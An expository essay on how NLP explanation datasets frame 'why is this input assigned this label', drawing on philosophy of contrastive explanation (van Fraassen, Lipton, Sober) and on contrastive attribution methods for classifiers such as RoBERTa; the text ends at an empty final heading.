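# Explaining a label: whether explanations must answer why-questions about the input, and how explanation datasets build that in

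## What is being asked when a label is explained?

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, an explanation dataset is a collection of examples in which people have written a reason for each answer to a task. Researchers use these datasets both for teaching language models to justify their outputs and for judging those justifications. Most of these datasets are built on the assumption that an explanation answers the question of why a given input has a given label. That question can be understood in more than one way, and what counts as a good answer depends on how it is understood.

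Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. In one example, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The pair of sentences is the input, and the answer, here "contradiction", is the label. A system that picks a label from a fixed set is a classifier, and the label that a dataset records as correct is the gold label. This pair comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which hired crowd workers to add explanations to an existing set of about 570,000 labelled pairs. One worker explained the contradiction by writing, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

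### Formats and uses

That sentence is a free-text explanation, written in the annotator's own words. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of several dozen such datasets, distinguish it from two other formats. A highlight consists of words or sentences selected from the input; for the race dog it might be "track" and "yard". A structured explanation is written in natural language but must follow rules on its form. In the review's example, which asks who sang the theme song of a James Bond film, the explanation has to pick out a sentence from the source paragraph, state that "the theme song" in that sentence is the song in the question, and derive the singer's name from the sentence.

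Many papers use "rationale" for a highlight, and some for a free-text explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, advise against using it for highlights, because "rationalization" implies that the system selecting the highlight has a human intention, which it may not have. The list of formats has also changed with the technology. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps highlights and natural-language explanations but lists chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, as the third format.

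Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for people's explanations. Researchers can use them as an extra training signal to help a classifier learn its task, as training data for a model that writes its own explanations, and as a reference for scoring the explanations a model writes. One dataset often serves all three purposes, although each requires something different from an explanation.

### The formula and three claims behind it

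The usual wording of the question comes from the same review. It starts from the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that explaining is a three-place relation, in which someone explains something to someone, and then asks what the "something" is in NLP. For the race-dog pair, a crowd worker explains the label, but the listener is unspecified. It could be a reader who doubts the label or a model in training, and those two are unlikely to need the same sentence.

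When the "something" is a label, the review says, dataset builders often gather explanations by asking why-questions, "such as 'why is [input] assigned [label]?'" The words "often" and "such as" make this an observation about how people collect data, and the review later says that "there is no all-encompassing definition of explanation". The example question doesn't specify what the annotator should cite or mention an alternative label.

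Several sections later in the review, Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that future datasets include contrast, either as answers to "why...instead of..." questions or as explanations for labels other than the gold one. They report knowing of no dataset with contrastive free-text or structured explanations. They therefore treat contrast as something a dataset builder would have to add, whereas Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question already has an implicit "rather than" in it. Wiegreffe and Marasović adopt his three-place relation but not this view.

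It helps, then, to pull apart three claims that the formula tends to carry along together:

- The why claim: an explanation of a label must answer a why-question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, adopts this as its definition, while granting that what- and how-questions get explanations too.
- The feature claim: the answer must cite parts or properties of the input.
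- The contrast claim: the why-question always means "why this label rather than another?" *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies this view to the decisions of models.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. The race-dog explanation, for example, clearly answers a why-question, but it is harder to say whether it cites the input. It mentions the track and the yard, yet it relies mainly on a fact about where race tracks usually are, which neither sentence contains. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works with a taxonomy that separates explanations based on the text from those based on world knowledge. The race-dog explanation seems to belong to the second group, as do many others in e-SNLI, where inference from background knowledge is the most common category.

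The explanation names no contrasting label. It answers "why not entailment?" well but "why not neutral?" less well, because "not usually" allows that some yards have a track.

### Three readings of "why"

The formula "Why is this input assigned this label?" is also in the passive voice, so it doesn't say who assigns the label. It can be read as three different questions, depending on who that is. In the table, the reply in the top row is from e-SNLI and the other two are invented.

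| Reading | A reply for the race-dog pair | What would make the reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the label correct? | A race track is not usually in someone's yard. | The fact is false, or it does not support "contradiction". |
| Why did a person choose it? | The number eight made her picture a stadium. | She had something else in mind. |
| Why did a model output it? | The word "yard" raised the score for "contradiction". | The word made no difference to the score. |

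*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) gives reason to doubt that the first two readings are equivalent, as they would be if careful people chose labels for the reasons that make them correct. Annotators chose their own labels for 122 NLI pairs and explained their choices, and each pair received at least ten explanations. In one pair, the premise has a speaker who is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another also chose contradiction, but reasoned that a person who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the speaker might complain about the heat as well. About 13% of the pairs in the dataset received clearly different reasons for the same label.

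Annotators can also give the same kind of reason for different labels. Hong and colleagues found some who all reasoned that the premise does not mention something, but disagreed on whether this made the pair neutral or contradictory. A shared label is only weak evidence of a shared reason. Hong and colleagues compared four annotators from the dataset of Jiang and colleagues, scoring the overlap in their categories of reasoning from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.62 on pairs where all four chose the same label and 0.54 where they chose three different labels. In another dataset, VariErr, the drop was larger, from 0.76 to 0.50.

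The race-track sentence explains why the label "contradiction" is correct, or why someone who had been told so could believe it. It cannot explain why the worker who wrote it chose that label, because Camburu and colleagues gave crowd workers the label along with the sentences. Wiegreffe and Marasović nonetheless list e-SNLI under datasets that "explain human decisions", which suggests that its explanations give a person's reasons for choosing a label. They note that this way of collecting explanations assumes the explainer agrees with the label, that studies of NLI have found the assumption inaccurate, and that ideally the same person would supply both label and explanation. Jiang and colleagues call explanations that meet this condition "ecologically valid". Such explanations can still be false, since people can be wrong about why they chose a label.

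The reading about the model differs most from the other two. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, never the premise, still found the correct label in 67% of cases, about twice the rate expected from guessing among three labels. It could do this because certain words in the hypothesis tend to occur with certain labels. Suppose such a classifier labels the race-dog pair a contradiction. The race-track sentence is still an excellent explanation of why the label is correct, but it is a false account of how the classifier chose it, because the classifier never saw the premise that mentions the track.

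### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for this split are plausibility, which is how well an explanation supports the label in people's eyes, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that much of the literature conflates the two. Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the right argument for solving the task.

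The mistake can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their paper on highlights has a smaller example. A film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" at its length. A system classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with bad reviews, but it highlights "disappointed". Readers would find the highlight plausible and learn nothing about the system's bias.

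Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this that apply to explanation datasets. Tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of the explanation, because people who could already see how the model works would not need one. The tests should not rely on gold labels either, because wrong outputs have explanations too. Researchers who score explanations against human-written ones are therefore measuring only plausibility. Training on human-written explanations has the same limit. A model trained on many sentences like the one about race tracks learns to write what people write in support of gold labels, but nothing in that training ties its explanations to its own processing.

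Faithfulness is also harder to define than plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify and so lose information, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Sun keeps both faithfulness and plausibility and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach their goal.

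A highlight is sufficient if it alone supports the label, and comprehensive if nothing left out also supports it. The highlight of "track" and "yard" is arguably both, because without those words the dog runs on one thing and around another, which is not a contradiction. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a film review in which the reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words on it. A highlight of only the quoted phrase is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the refusal also supports a negative label. Wiegreffe and Marasović regard sufficiency as a requirement on any highlight, and comprehensiveness as a convenience for measuring faithfulness.

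"Why" is ambiguous here too, because "supports" can mean supports for a reader or for a model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the two properties in the second sense, as the effect on a model's output of removing the highlighted words or keeping only those words. The two senses can differ when, for example, a review contains "great" twice. An annotator who marks one occurrence has justified the label for a reader, but the model may have used the other.

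### Labels and events

The formula can also be confused with a question about the world, such as "Why is the dog wearing a number?" The answer "because it is running in a race" explains something in the world without involving a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish datasets on this basis. Datasets that explain decisions about labels contain triples of input, label and explanation, while datasets that explain events contain pairs, in which the explanation is itself the answer to the task. In their example, a question asks how to separate an egg yolk, and the gold answer says to squeeze a water bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. That answer already explains how to do something. An explanation of why it is the right answer would add that suction supplies the force to pull the yolk out.

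Some datasets explain both the label and the input. One labels social media posts as biased or not. For a post against lowering standards "just to hire more women", the recorded explanation is that the post implies women are less qualified. This justifies the label and also interprets the post. The review covers such mixed cases but leaves out datasets that explain only events, partly because almost any test of reasoning could count as one.

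The boundary matters for the three claims because most theory about why-questions concerns events. Miller starts from the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and he sets aside non-causal explanation, such as explaining what a remark meant. A person's choice of "contradiction" is an event with a causal history, and so is a model's output. The contradiction between the two sentences about the dog is not an event, and nothing caused it in the way a collision causes a dent. The race-track sentence gives grounds for a judgement. Theories of causal explanation therefore apply fairly directly to questions about an annotator or a model, but applying them to the correctness of a label requires an argument.

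## Does every why-question contain a hidden "rather than"?

The contrast claim reached AI from philosophy and psychology, and its best-known philosophical version doesn't depend on causes. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the idea that an explanation is an answer, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. In his view, the words "Why is this conductor warped?" do not yet fix a question. Three further things do:

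- The topic is the proposition that the questioner takes to be true and wants a reason for, here that this conductor is warped.
- The contrast class is a set containing the topic and its alternatives. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape.
- The relevance relation is the kind of reason wanted. It could be the events that led up to the warping, a standing condition such as a magnetic field, or the function that a warped conductor has in a power station.

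A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X the contrast class. Anyone who gives this answer asserts that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A is a reason of the kind wanted. A why-question therefore presupposes that P is true, that no other member of X is true, and that at least one truth is a reason of that kind. If the speakers' shared background knowledge does not imply that P is the only true member of X, the question does not arise and should be rejected.

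For the race-dog pair, the topic is that the label is "contradiction", and the obvious contrast class is the three NLI labels. The relevance relation separates the three readings of "why": grounds for the label, an annotator's reasons, or a model's processing. The formula "Why is this input assigned this label?" specifies only the topic, so the reader has to supply the contrast class and the relevance relation. "Why contradiction rather than neutral?" also presupposes that only one of the two labels is right. That may be false where careful annotators defend both, as they did for the speaker who was sick of winter, and the question would then have no answer.

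### The argument from ambiguity

Contrastivists hold that all explanation is contrastive, and their main argument is that a bare why-question is ambiguous. Shan's review of the debate, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, gives the example "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" The questioner might want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, or why this sample burned rather than the others. The light that hot copper gives off explains why it burned green rather than yellow. A lit match explains why there was a fire but not its colour, and if someone lit every sample, the match doesn't explain why this one burned rather than the others either. Since the answers differ, contrastivists conclude that nobody can answer the bare question until the contrast is specified.

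Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, points out that examples cannot prove a general claim, and that an opponent can redescribe them. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The contrastivist Alan Garfinkel took this to show that they had different questions in mind. Sutton's was why he robbed banks rather than other places, and the priest's was why he robbed rather than living honestly. But an opponent can say that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks and the priest wanted to know something more, or that Sutton gave one part of the full explanation and the priest wanted another. Both replies seem coherent. The ambiguity argument shows that a contrast helps to pick out the wanted answer, but not that every why-question contains one.

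### Can anything explain anything?

Critics have objected more to van Fraassen's relevance relation than to his contrast class. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that he puts no limits on the relation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe Kitcher and Salmon's example, in which the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other dates in that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions that day would then count as an explanation of why he died on that date. Without limits on the relation, almost any truth could count as an explanation of almost any other.

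Lloyd and Anderson reply that this misreads van Fraassen, who allows only factors that accepted science lists as relevant and lets the context choose among those. He would therefore reject the astrological question without considering any answer to it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, had already tried to rule out this kind of reply. They argue that if van Fraassen adds constraints strong enough to avoid "anything goes", he must accept that theories have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* finds the appeal to accepted science plausible but deflationary. This appeal gives little guidance when scientists agree that a model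 is true but disagree about whether it explains anything.

The gap is wider for labels, because no settled theory lists the facts that bear on whether one everyday sentence contradicts another. The nearest substitute is the task's own definition of its labels. For example, the hypothesis about the race dog contains the word "yard". Someone investigating a classifier's shortcuts would accept that fact as a relevant answer, but someone asking whether the label is correct would not. Adding "rather than neutral" to the question doesn't show which of them is asking. So even if the contrast claim is true, naming the foil fills only one of the two gaps in the formula.

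### Three accounts of "why P rather than Q?"

Whether or not every why-question contains a hidden contrast, people do ask why one thing happened rather than another. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton compares three accounts of what answers such questions.

On the exclusion account, the explainer explains P and then notes that P ruled out Q. David Lewis proposed that the explainer must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lipton's own difference account requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. He models it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one factor. If an effect occurs only in the case with that factor, the factor is a cause.

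Lipton's test case is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. The exclusion account cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones has it, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. Smith's syphilis is a good answer if only he had syphilis, but not if both men did. Yet it still counts as an answer on Lewis's account when both had it, since Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones.

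The other test is Lewis's own example of why he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Monash had invited him. He also liked to go where he had good friends, but he had them in both places. Lewis's account correctly counts the invitation, but not the friendships, as an explanation. The exclusion account has to count the friendships too, because anything that helps explain why he was at Monash also explains, by exclusion, why he was not at Oxford.

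Suppose that Oxford had invited him as well. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton considers whether Lewis could repair the account by appealing to kinds of cause rather than particular causes. If Lewis goes only where someone invites him, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. The repaired account would therefore reject the invitation as an explanation even when only Monash had invited him.

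The table shows whether each account accepts the syphilis or the Monash invitation as an explanation of the contrast.

| Account | Only Smith had syphilis | Both men had syphilis | Only Monash invited Lewis | Both universities invited him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lipton | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Lipton's verdicts match ordinary judgement in every column, but he admits the account is too simple. It does not specify how broadly to describe a cause, or which absences count. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton is unsure whether a mere absence is enough, or whether the missing counterpart must be something that would have caused Q. Real cases also tend to differ in several ways, and some of the differences have opposing effects.

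His difference account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. This remaining difficulty matters most for labels, because "Why contradiction rather than neutral?" also concerns a single case, one pair of sentences.

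Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, offers an account that needs no second case. If a coin has a heavy bias towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, and one cause accounts both for what happened and for what did not. On Sober's account, X explains why E is true rather than A under three conditions. X, E and not-A must all be true, X must adequately describe what caused E and what caused not-A, and X must make E more probable than A:

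Pr_X(E) > Pr_X(A)

A coin's fairness does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Sober also discusses an urn that holds four red balls for every green one, and no other colours. If someone draws a green ball, the make-up of the urn explains why the ball was green rather than purple, because it gives purple a probability of zero, but not why it was green rather than red.

Lipton has a separate argument for why people use foils. Suppose a car is belching black smoke, and God gives the driver a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. Many of the conditions in the derivation are also needed for the engine to run at all, so removing one might only stop the car. An answer to "Why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is far more likely to lead the driver to the fault. A well-chosen foil holds fixed whatever the two cases share, even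 if the questioner doesn't know what that is. This is a good reason to ask contrastive questions, but no reason to think that every why-question already is one, and Gijsbers reports that Lipton was agnostic about that.

### The case for plain explanation

Non-contrastivists hold that explaining P is the basic task and that explaining "P rather than Q" reduces to it. Temple and Carroll take the contrast to mean "P and not Q", with a separate explanation for each half. Ruben takes it to mean that P happened and "eclipsed" Q, which roughly means that P prevented Q.

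Both reductions have trouble with familiar cases. When P and Q exclude each other, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P, so the same explanation should work for every foil. But in Sober's version of the Sutton story, different foils need different explanations. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because the bank had more money, and the bank rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them. Ruben's reduction fails on paresis because Smith's illness eclipsed nothing, though Gijsbers notes that Ruben later allowed relations other than eclipsing.

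Lipton gives a counterexample, which Gijsbers quotes, to the view that explaining a contrast includes explaining the plain fact. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out. Carroll accepts the view's consequence that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds that hard to believe. A man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand might say, when asked why, that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but hardly why he is stabbing himself.

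Hitchcock's reduction can handle this example. He holds that to explain P rather than Q is to explain P on the assumption that one of the two happened. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one he saw. Shan doubts that the result is non-contrastive, since the foil has only moved into the background assumptions. Sober objects that Hitchcock requires the explanation to change the probability of P but not to favour P over Q.

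These reductions concern contrastive questions. A more direct challenge is to find a plain question with no contrast in it. Markwick, building on Humphreys, gives the example of copper burning with a green flame. Someone might want to know why the copper burned with exactly this colour "without wondering, for example, why it was green rather than red". A contrastivist can answer that the contrast is with all other colours. Gijsbers therefore imagines a questioner who rejects every specific contrast, whether green rather than another colour or a flame rather than some other green object. The contrastivist can then only suggest "rather than there not being a green flame here". Ruben calls this kind of addition a "tedious pleonasm", and Gijsbers and Shan call it ad hoc.

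That criticism seems right. If "rather than not" counts as a contrast, the claim that every why-question contains a contrast can't be false, and it doesn't help the person answering decide what to mention.

Strevens uses the same fallback to argue that contrastivism is false. In Shan's outline, a contrastivist must read "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" Strevens concludes that this reading is wrong, because an answer to the longer question has to explain why not-P did not occur, while an answer to "why P?" does not. As outlined, the argument is less than convincing, because the non-occurrence of not-P is the occurrence of P. Shan objects instead that the contrastivist can choose a foil other than not-P. The dispute then depends on whether anyone can explain P without a contrast, which is also the question in the green flame example.

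Gijsbers thinks the two sides can be reconciled. He treats a contrastive explanation as a fragment of a full, non-contrastive one, which is what one would get by answering every possible contrast. Suppose a colleague falls past the office window. It is true but unhelpful to say that he was falling past a higher window a second earlier. A full explanation would include his state of mind, his medical history and much else. But Gijsbers adds that a complete answer to "why is he falling rather than safely inside?" would be nearly as long. Since both sorts of explanation are always incomplete in practice, he concludes that the dispute is verbal.

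Shan finds this promising but asks what remains of the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations. If non-contrastive explanations are full explanations, then none exist. The contrastive explanations that people do give involve several contrasts at once, in the cause as well as the effect. Shan suggests that explanation may be relative to interests in a way that calls for a theory without contrasts.

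A full explanation of why a label is correct is easier to give than Gijsbers's examples suggest. NLI has only three labels, so "rather than not a contradiction" means "rather than entailment or neutral", and an explainer who addresses both foils has also answered the plain question. The same is not true of explaining why an annotator chose the label or why a model produced it, because the causal history there is as open-ended as that of the colleague's fall.

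### The race dog, foil by foil

Lewis, Lipton and Sober all write about causes. For the correctness of a label, the nearest equivalent to a cause is a ground, a fact that counts in favour of the label. Khalifa's version of contrastivism, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, makes it easier to move from causes to grounds. He treats an explanation as a reply to an objection. The explainer accepts P and denies Q, where Q is something a person could reasonably have expected in the circumstances, and someone doubts that the explainer is entitled to do both. Copernicus, for example, had to explain why the stars look fixed if the Earth moves, and he replied that they are much further away than people had assumed. Khalifa's account concerns which inferences a person may make, and so does an NLI label.

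The crowd worker's explanation was that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. If the foil is "entailment", a reader who expected that label would have to think that a dog on the track must be in his yard. The worker's sentence removes any reason to think so. It is stronger than it needs to be, because a single track outside a yard would show that a dog on a track isn't necessarily in his yard.

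When the foil is "neutral", the sentence fails to explain the label, because "not usually" allows exceptions. A dog running on a track in his own yard would make both the premise and the hypothesis true. The worker has shown that the hypothesis is unlikely given the premise, which is compatible with "neutral" and, if contradiction is defined strictly, even supports it. Similarly, the make-up of Sober's urn rules out purple but leaves red as the likelier colour. A reader who takes "contradiction" to mean "almost certainly false" will accept the explanation more readily, so whether it succeeds depends partly on how strictly a dataset defines its labels.

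A reply to the neutral foil would be something like "A dog cannot run on a race track and around his yard at the same time." This assumes that the two sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. If they describe different dogs, or one dog on different days, both can be true and the pair is neutral. Someone who asks "why not neutral?" may be doubting this assumption, which the worker's sentence does not mention.

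The foil can also be another input. Suppose a second pair has the same premise, but its hypothesis is "A white race dog runs on a track" and its label is "entailment". Someone could ask why the original pair is a contradiction while this one is not. Both cases are actual, as with Smith and Jones, so Lipton's account applies directly. Only the original hypothesis puts the dog in his yard, and the race-track sentence partly explains why that difference matters.

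Nothing in the sentence reveals which of these contrasts the worker had in mind, or whether there was one.

### "Always" and "often" in AI

Hilton took the contrast claim from Hesslow, who proposed that causal explanation compares the case in question with a counterfactual one. AI researchers learned of Hilton's claim largely through Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which calls contrastive explanation one of the most important findings for the field.

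Miller applies the idea to labels by imagining a system that sorts images of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Asked why an image is labelled as a beetle rather than a spider, the system can cite the animal's six legs and leave out eyes, wings and stingers. Whether this short answer is enough depends on the foil. Bees and flies also have six legs in Miller's table of features, so the same answer would not explain why the image is labelled as a beetle rather than a fly. The system would have to cite the number of eyes instead.

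In his survey, Miller writes in one place that an explanation is always of the form "Why P rather than Q?", but in another only that most authors in the area think all why-questions are contrastive. *Explainable AI* (2017) likewise attributes that view to most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists in the field. Agreement among most researchers does not show that the view holds without exception.

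Miller's main argument is that people ask for explanations when something surprises them. They expected one event and observed another, so the expected event is the foil. This works for questions that come from surprise, but Miller also lists other motives, including curiosity and a teacher's wish to test her students. He also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, and recognise "plain fact" questions with no hidden foil. They think people typically ask these out of curiosity, and that a good answer traces an unbroken causal chain. A dataset builder who asks a crowd worker to explain a gold label resembles the teacher more than the surprised observer, because the builder already has the label and need not have expected another one.

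The survey's other support also falls short of showing that every why-question contains a hidden "rather than". Miller, following Lipton, argues that contrastive explanations are easier to give because they need not cover every cause, which makes them useful but not universal. He also cites user studies by Lim and Dey, which found only that people commonly asked "Why not ...?" questions. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) reports a recent experiment in which people chose an unstated foil mainly by considering what could have happened instead. Participants could choose only among contrasts, so they could not indicate that the questioner meant none. Together, this evidence supports the claim that why-questions often imply a contrast, but not that they always do.

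Later papers use both wordings. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) repeats that explanations are always contrastive. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton and applies his words to a vehicle that drove down road A. Its foil is that the vehicle did not drive down road A, which is the "rather than not" that Ruben thought empty, although the example then treats it as a choice between routes. *Why this and not that?* (2025) says only that people often prefer a comparison even when they have not asked for one.

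*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests how explanations could have a strong tendency to be contrastive without a rule requiring it. It assumes only that "why" and "because" communicate that one thing depends on another, and argues that several hallmarks of explanation that earlier theories built in emerge "softly" from the dynamics of conversation. If contrast is one of those hallmarks, a speaker who answers a why-question will usually address an alternative because the listener seems to have one in mind, and will not need to when the listener does not. Jacovi and Goldberg, who brought fact and foil into NLP, also say that people often derive the foil from context. They took the terms from Lipton, who claims in *Making a Difference* that "many why-questions are contrastive".

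## What changes when a classifier's explanation names the alternative label?

Lipton's account of contrast worked least well for single cases, such as a thermometer with no second thermometer beside it. A classifier's output is also a single case, but it can be compared with the labels the classifier did not choose. The classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the one with the highest score. The scores of the chosen label (the fact) and the alternative (the foil) are computed from the same words, so an explainer can calculate what separates the two.

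Attribution methods explain an output by giving each word of the input a share of some number that the model computes. Ordinary attribution divides up y_l(x), the score of the label l for the input x. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, define the contrastive version by replacing that score with a difference, where f is the foil:

y_l(x) − y_f(x)

A word that adds equally to both labels' scores cannot explain why the classifier chose one over the other, however much it adds to each. Similarly, six legs cannot explain the label "beetle" rather than "fly" in Miller's arthropod example, because both insects have six.

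Suppose a linear classifier sorts short biographies by occupation, with each word adding a fixed amount to each label's score. It assigns the label "nurse" to a biography that contains the words "hospital" and "nursing".

| Word | Nurse | Physician | Dentist | Nurse − physician | Nurse − dentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| nursing | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
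| Total | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

When the explanation names no alternative label, "hospital" is the most important word. When the alternative is "physician", "hospital" has no importance and only "nursing" separates the two labels, but "hospital" ranks first again when the alternative is "dentist". All three rankings correctly describe the same calculation, though "hospital" doesn't help a reader who wonders why the person wasn't labeled a physician.

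Even without a foil, the ranking of words depends on whether the explanation is of the label's score or its probability. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities, and a label's probability depends only on how far its score is from the others. "Nurse" has a probability of 0.82, which falls to 0.57 without "hospital" and to 0.47 without "nursing". So "nursing" matters more to the probability, even though "hospital" matters more to the score. Anyone who explains the probability is therefore asking "why nurse rather than physician or dentist?", whether or not they mention a foil. Whether a plain why-question about a classifier has an implicit "rather than" thus depends partly on which of the two quantities is being explained.

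### Two labels and more than two

With only two labels, naming the alternative makes almost no difference to the explanation. Some two-label classifiers have a single score, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. The foil's score is then −y_l(x), so the difference between the two scores is 2y_l(x). Every word's contribution doubles, and the ranking of the words stays the same. Other classifiers compute a separate score for each label, and a word could in principle raise both. Standard training works against this, because each update to one label's final weights comes with an equal and opposite update to the other's.

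Eberle and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. As expected, the ordinary and contrastive methods produced nearly the same highlights, with an agreement score of 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that with two classes, the ordinary method already compares the evidence for one class with the evidence for the other. Two-class sentiment datasets are therefore a poor place to test whether contrast matters.

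They also found little difference between the two methods with five medical occupations and with eight classes of animals. The argument about two labels does not explain these results, but the linear example suggests a reason. Naming a foil changes a word's importance only if the word also affects the foil's score. Every dentist's biography they inspected contained a specialised word such as "dental", which is unlikely to have much effect on any other occupation's score. A foil should matter most when two labels share much of their evidence, as "nurse" and "physician" do in the table.

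### The direction that separates two labels

A neural classifier is not linear in its words, but its last step usually is. The method in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* uses that step to isolate what separates a fact from a foil:

1. The model turns the text into a vector h, a long list of numbers.
2. The last layer has a vector of weights w for each label, and a label's score is the product of its weights with h. The difference between the scores of fact and foil is therefore u·h, where u = w_fact − w_foil.
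3. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both scores. The method discards that part by projecting h onto u, which gives C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h.
4. To test a word, the researcher masks it and repeats the calculation. To test a more abstract feature, such as gender, the researcher removes the information about it from h.

The measure of importance is the change in the fact's share of the probability that fact and foil have between them. With p for probabilities before the removal and q for those after it,

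δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

δ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the removed item favoured the fact over this foil. In the invented biography, removing "hospital" gives a δ of 0 against "physician" and 0.30 against "dentist". Removing "nursing" gives 0.38 and 0.04. Since the fact's share depends only on u·h, δ is the same score difference on a bounded scale.

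The paper applies this to a RoBERTa model trained on NLI. Researchers already knew that such models lean towards "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. The new measure shows which alternative label this overlap counts against. When the model predicted entailment, word overlap had a δ of 0.433 against "neutral" but only 0.006 against "contradiction". Negation words in the hypothesis favoured "contradiction" mainly over "entailment" (0.195) and much less over "neutral" (0.051). An attribution without a foil would have shown only that overlap favours "entailment" and negation favours "contradiction".

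Naming the foil adds little when a shortcut has a similar effect against either one, as with cues that let a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone. These cues had almost no effect against either foil in the MultiNLI dataset. In SNLI, the set of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, they had a large effect against both, at 0.505 for "contradiction" and 0.463 for "neutral".

In a second test, on biographies from 27 occupations, the effect of gender was largest for "paralegal" against "attorney" (δ = 0.804), followed by "professor" against "teacher" (δ = 0.225). In the data, 9% of paralegals were men, compared with 62% of attorneys. The model thus relied on gender mostly to separate occupations whose biographies are otherwise similar.

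The paper also offers some support for the contrast claim. In its examples of NLI errors, the highlight found without a foil usually matched the highlight for one of the two possible foils. The paper suggests that the plain explanation may therefore be implicitly contrastive. But it gives only a few examples, and with two possible foils, a match with one of them is likely anyway.

### One word out of tens of thousands

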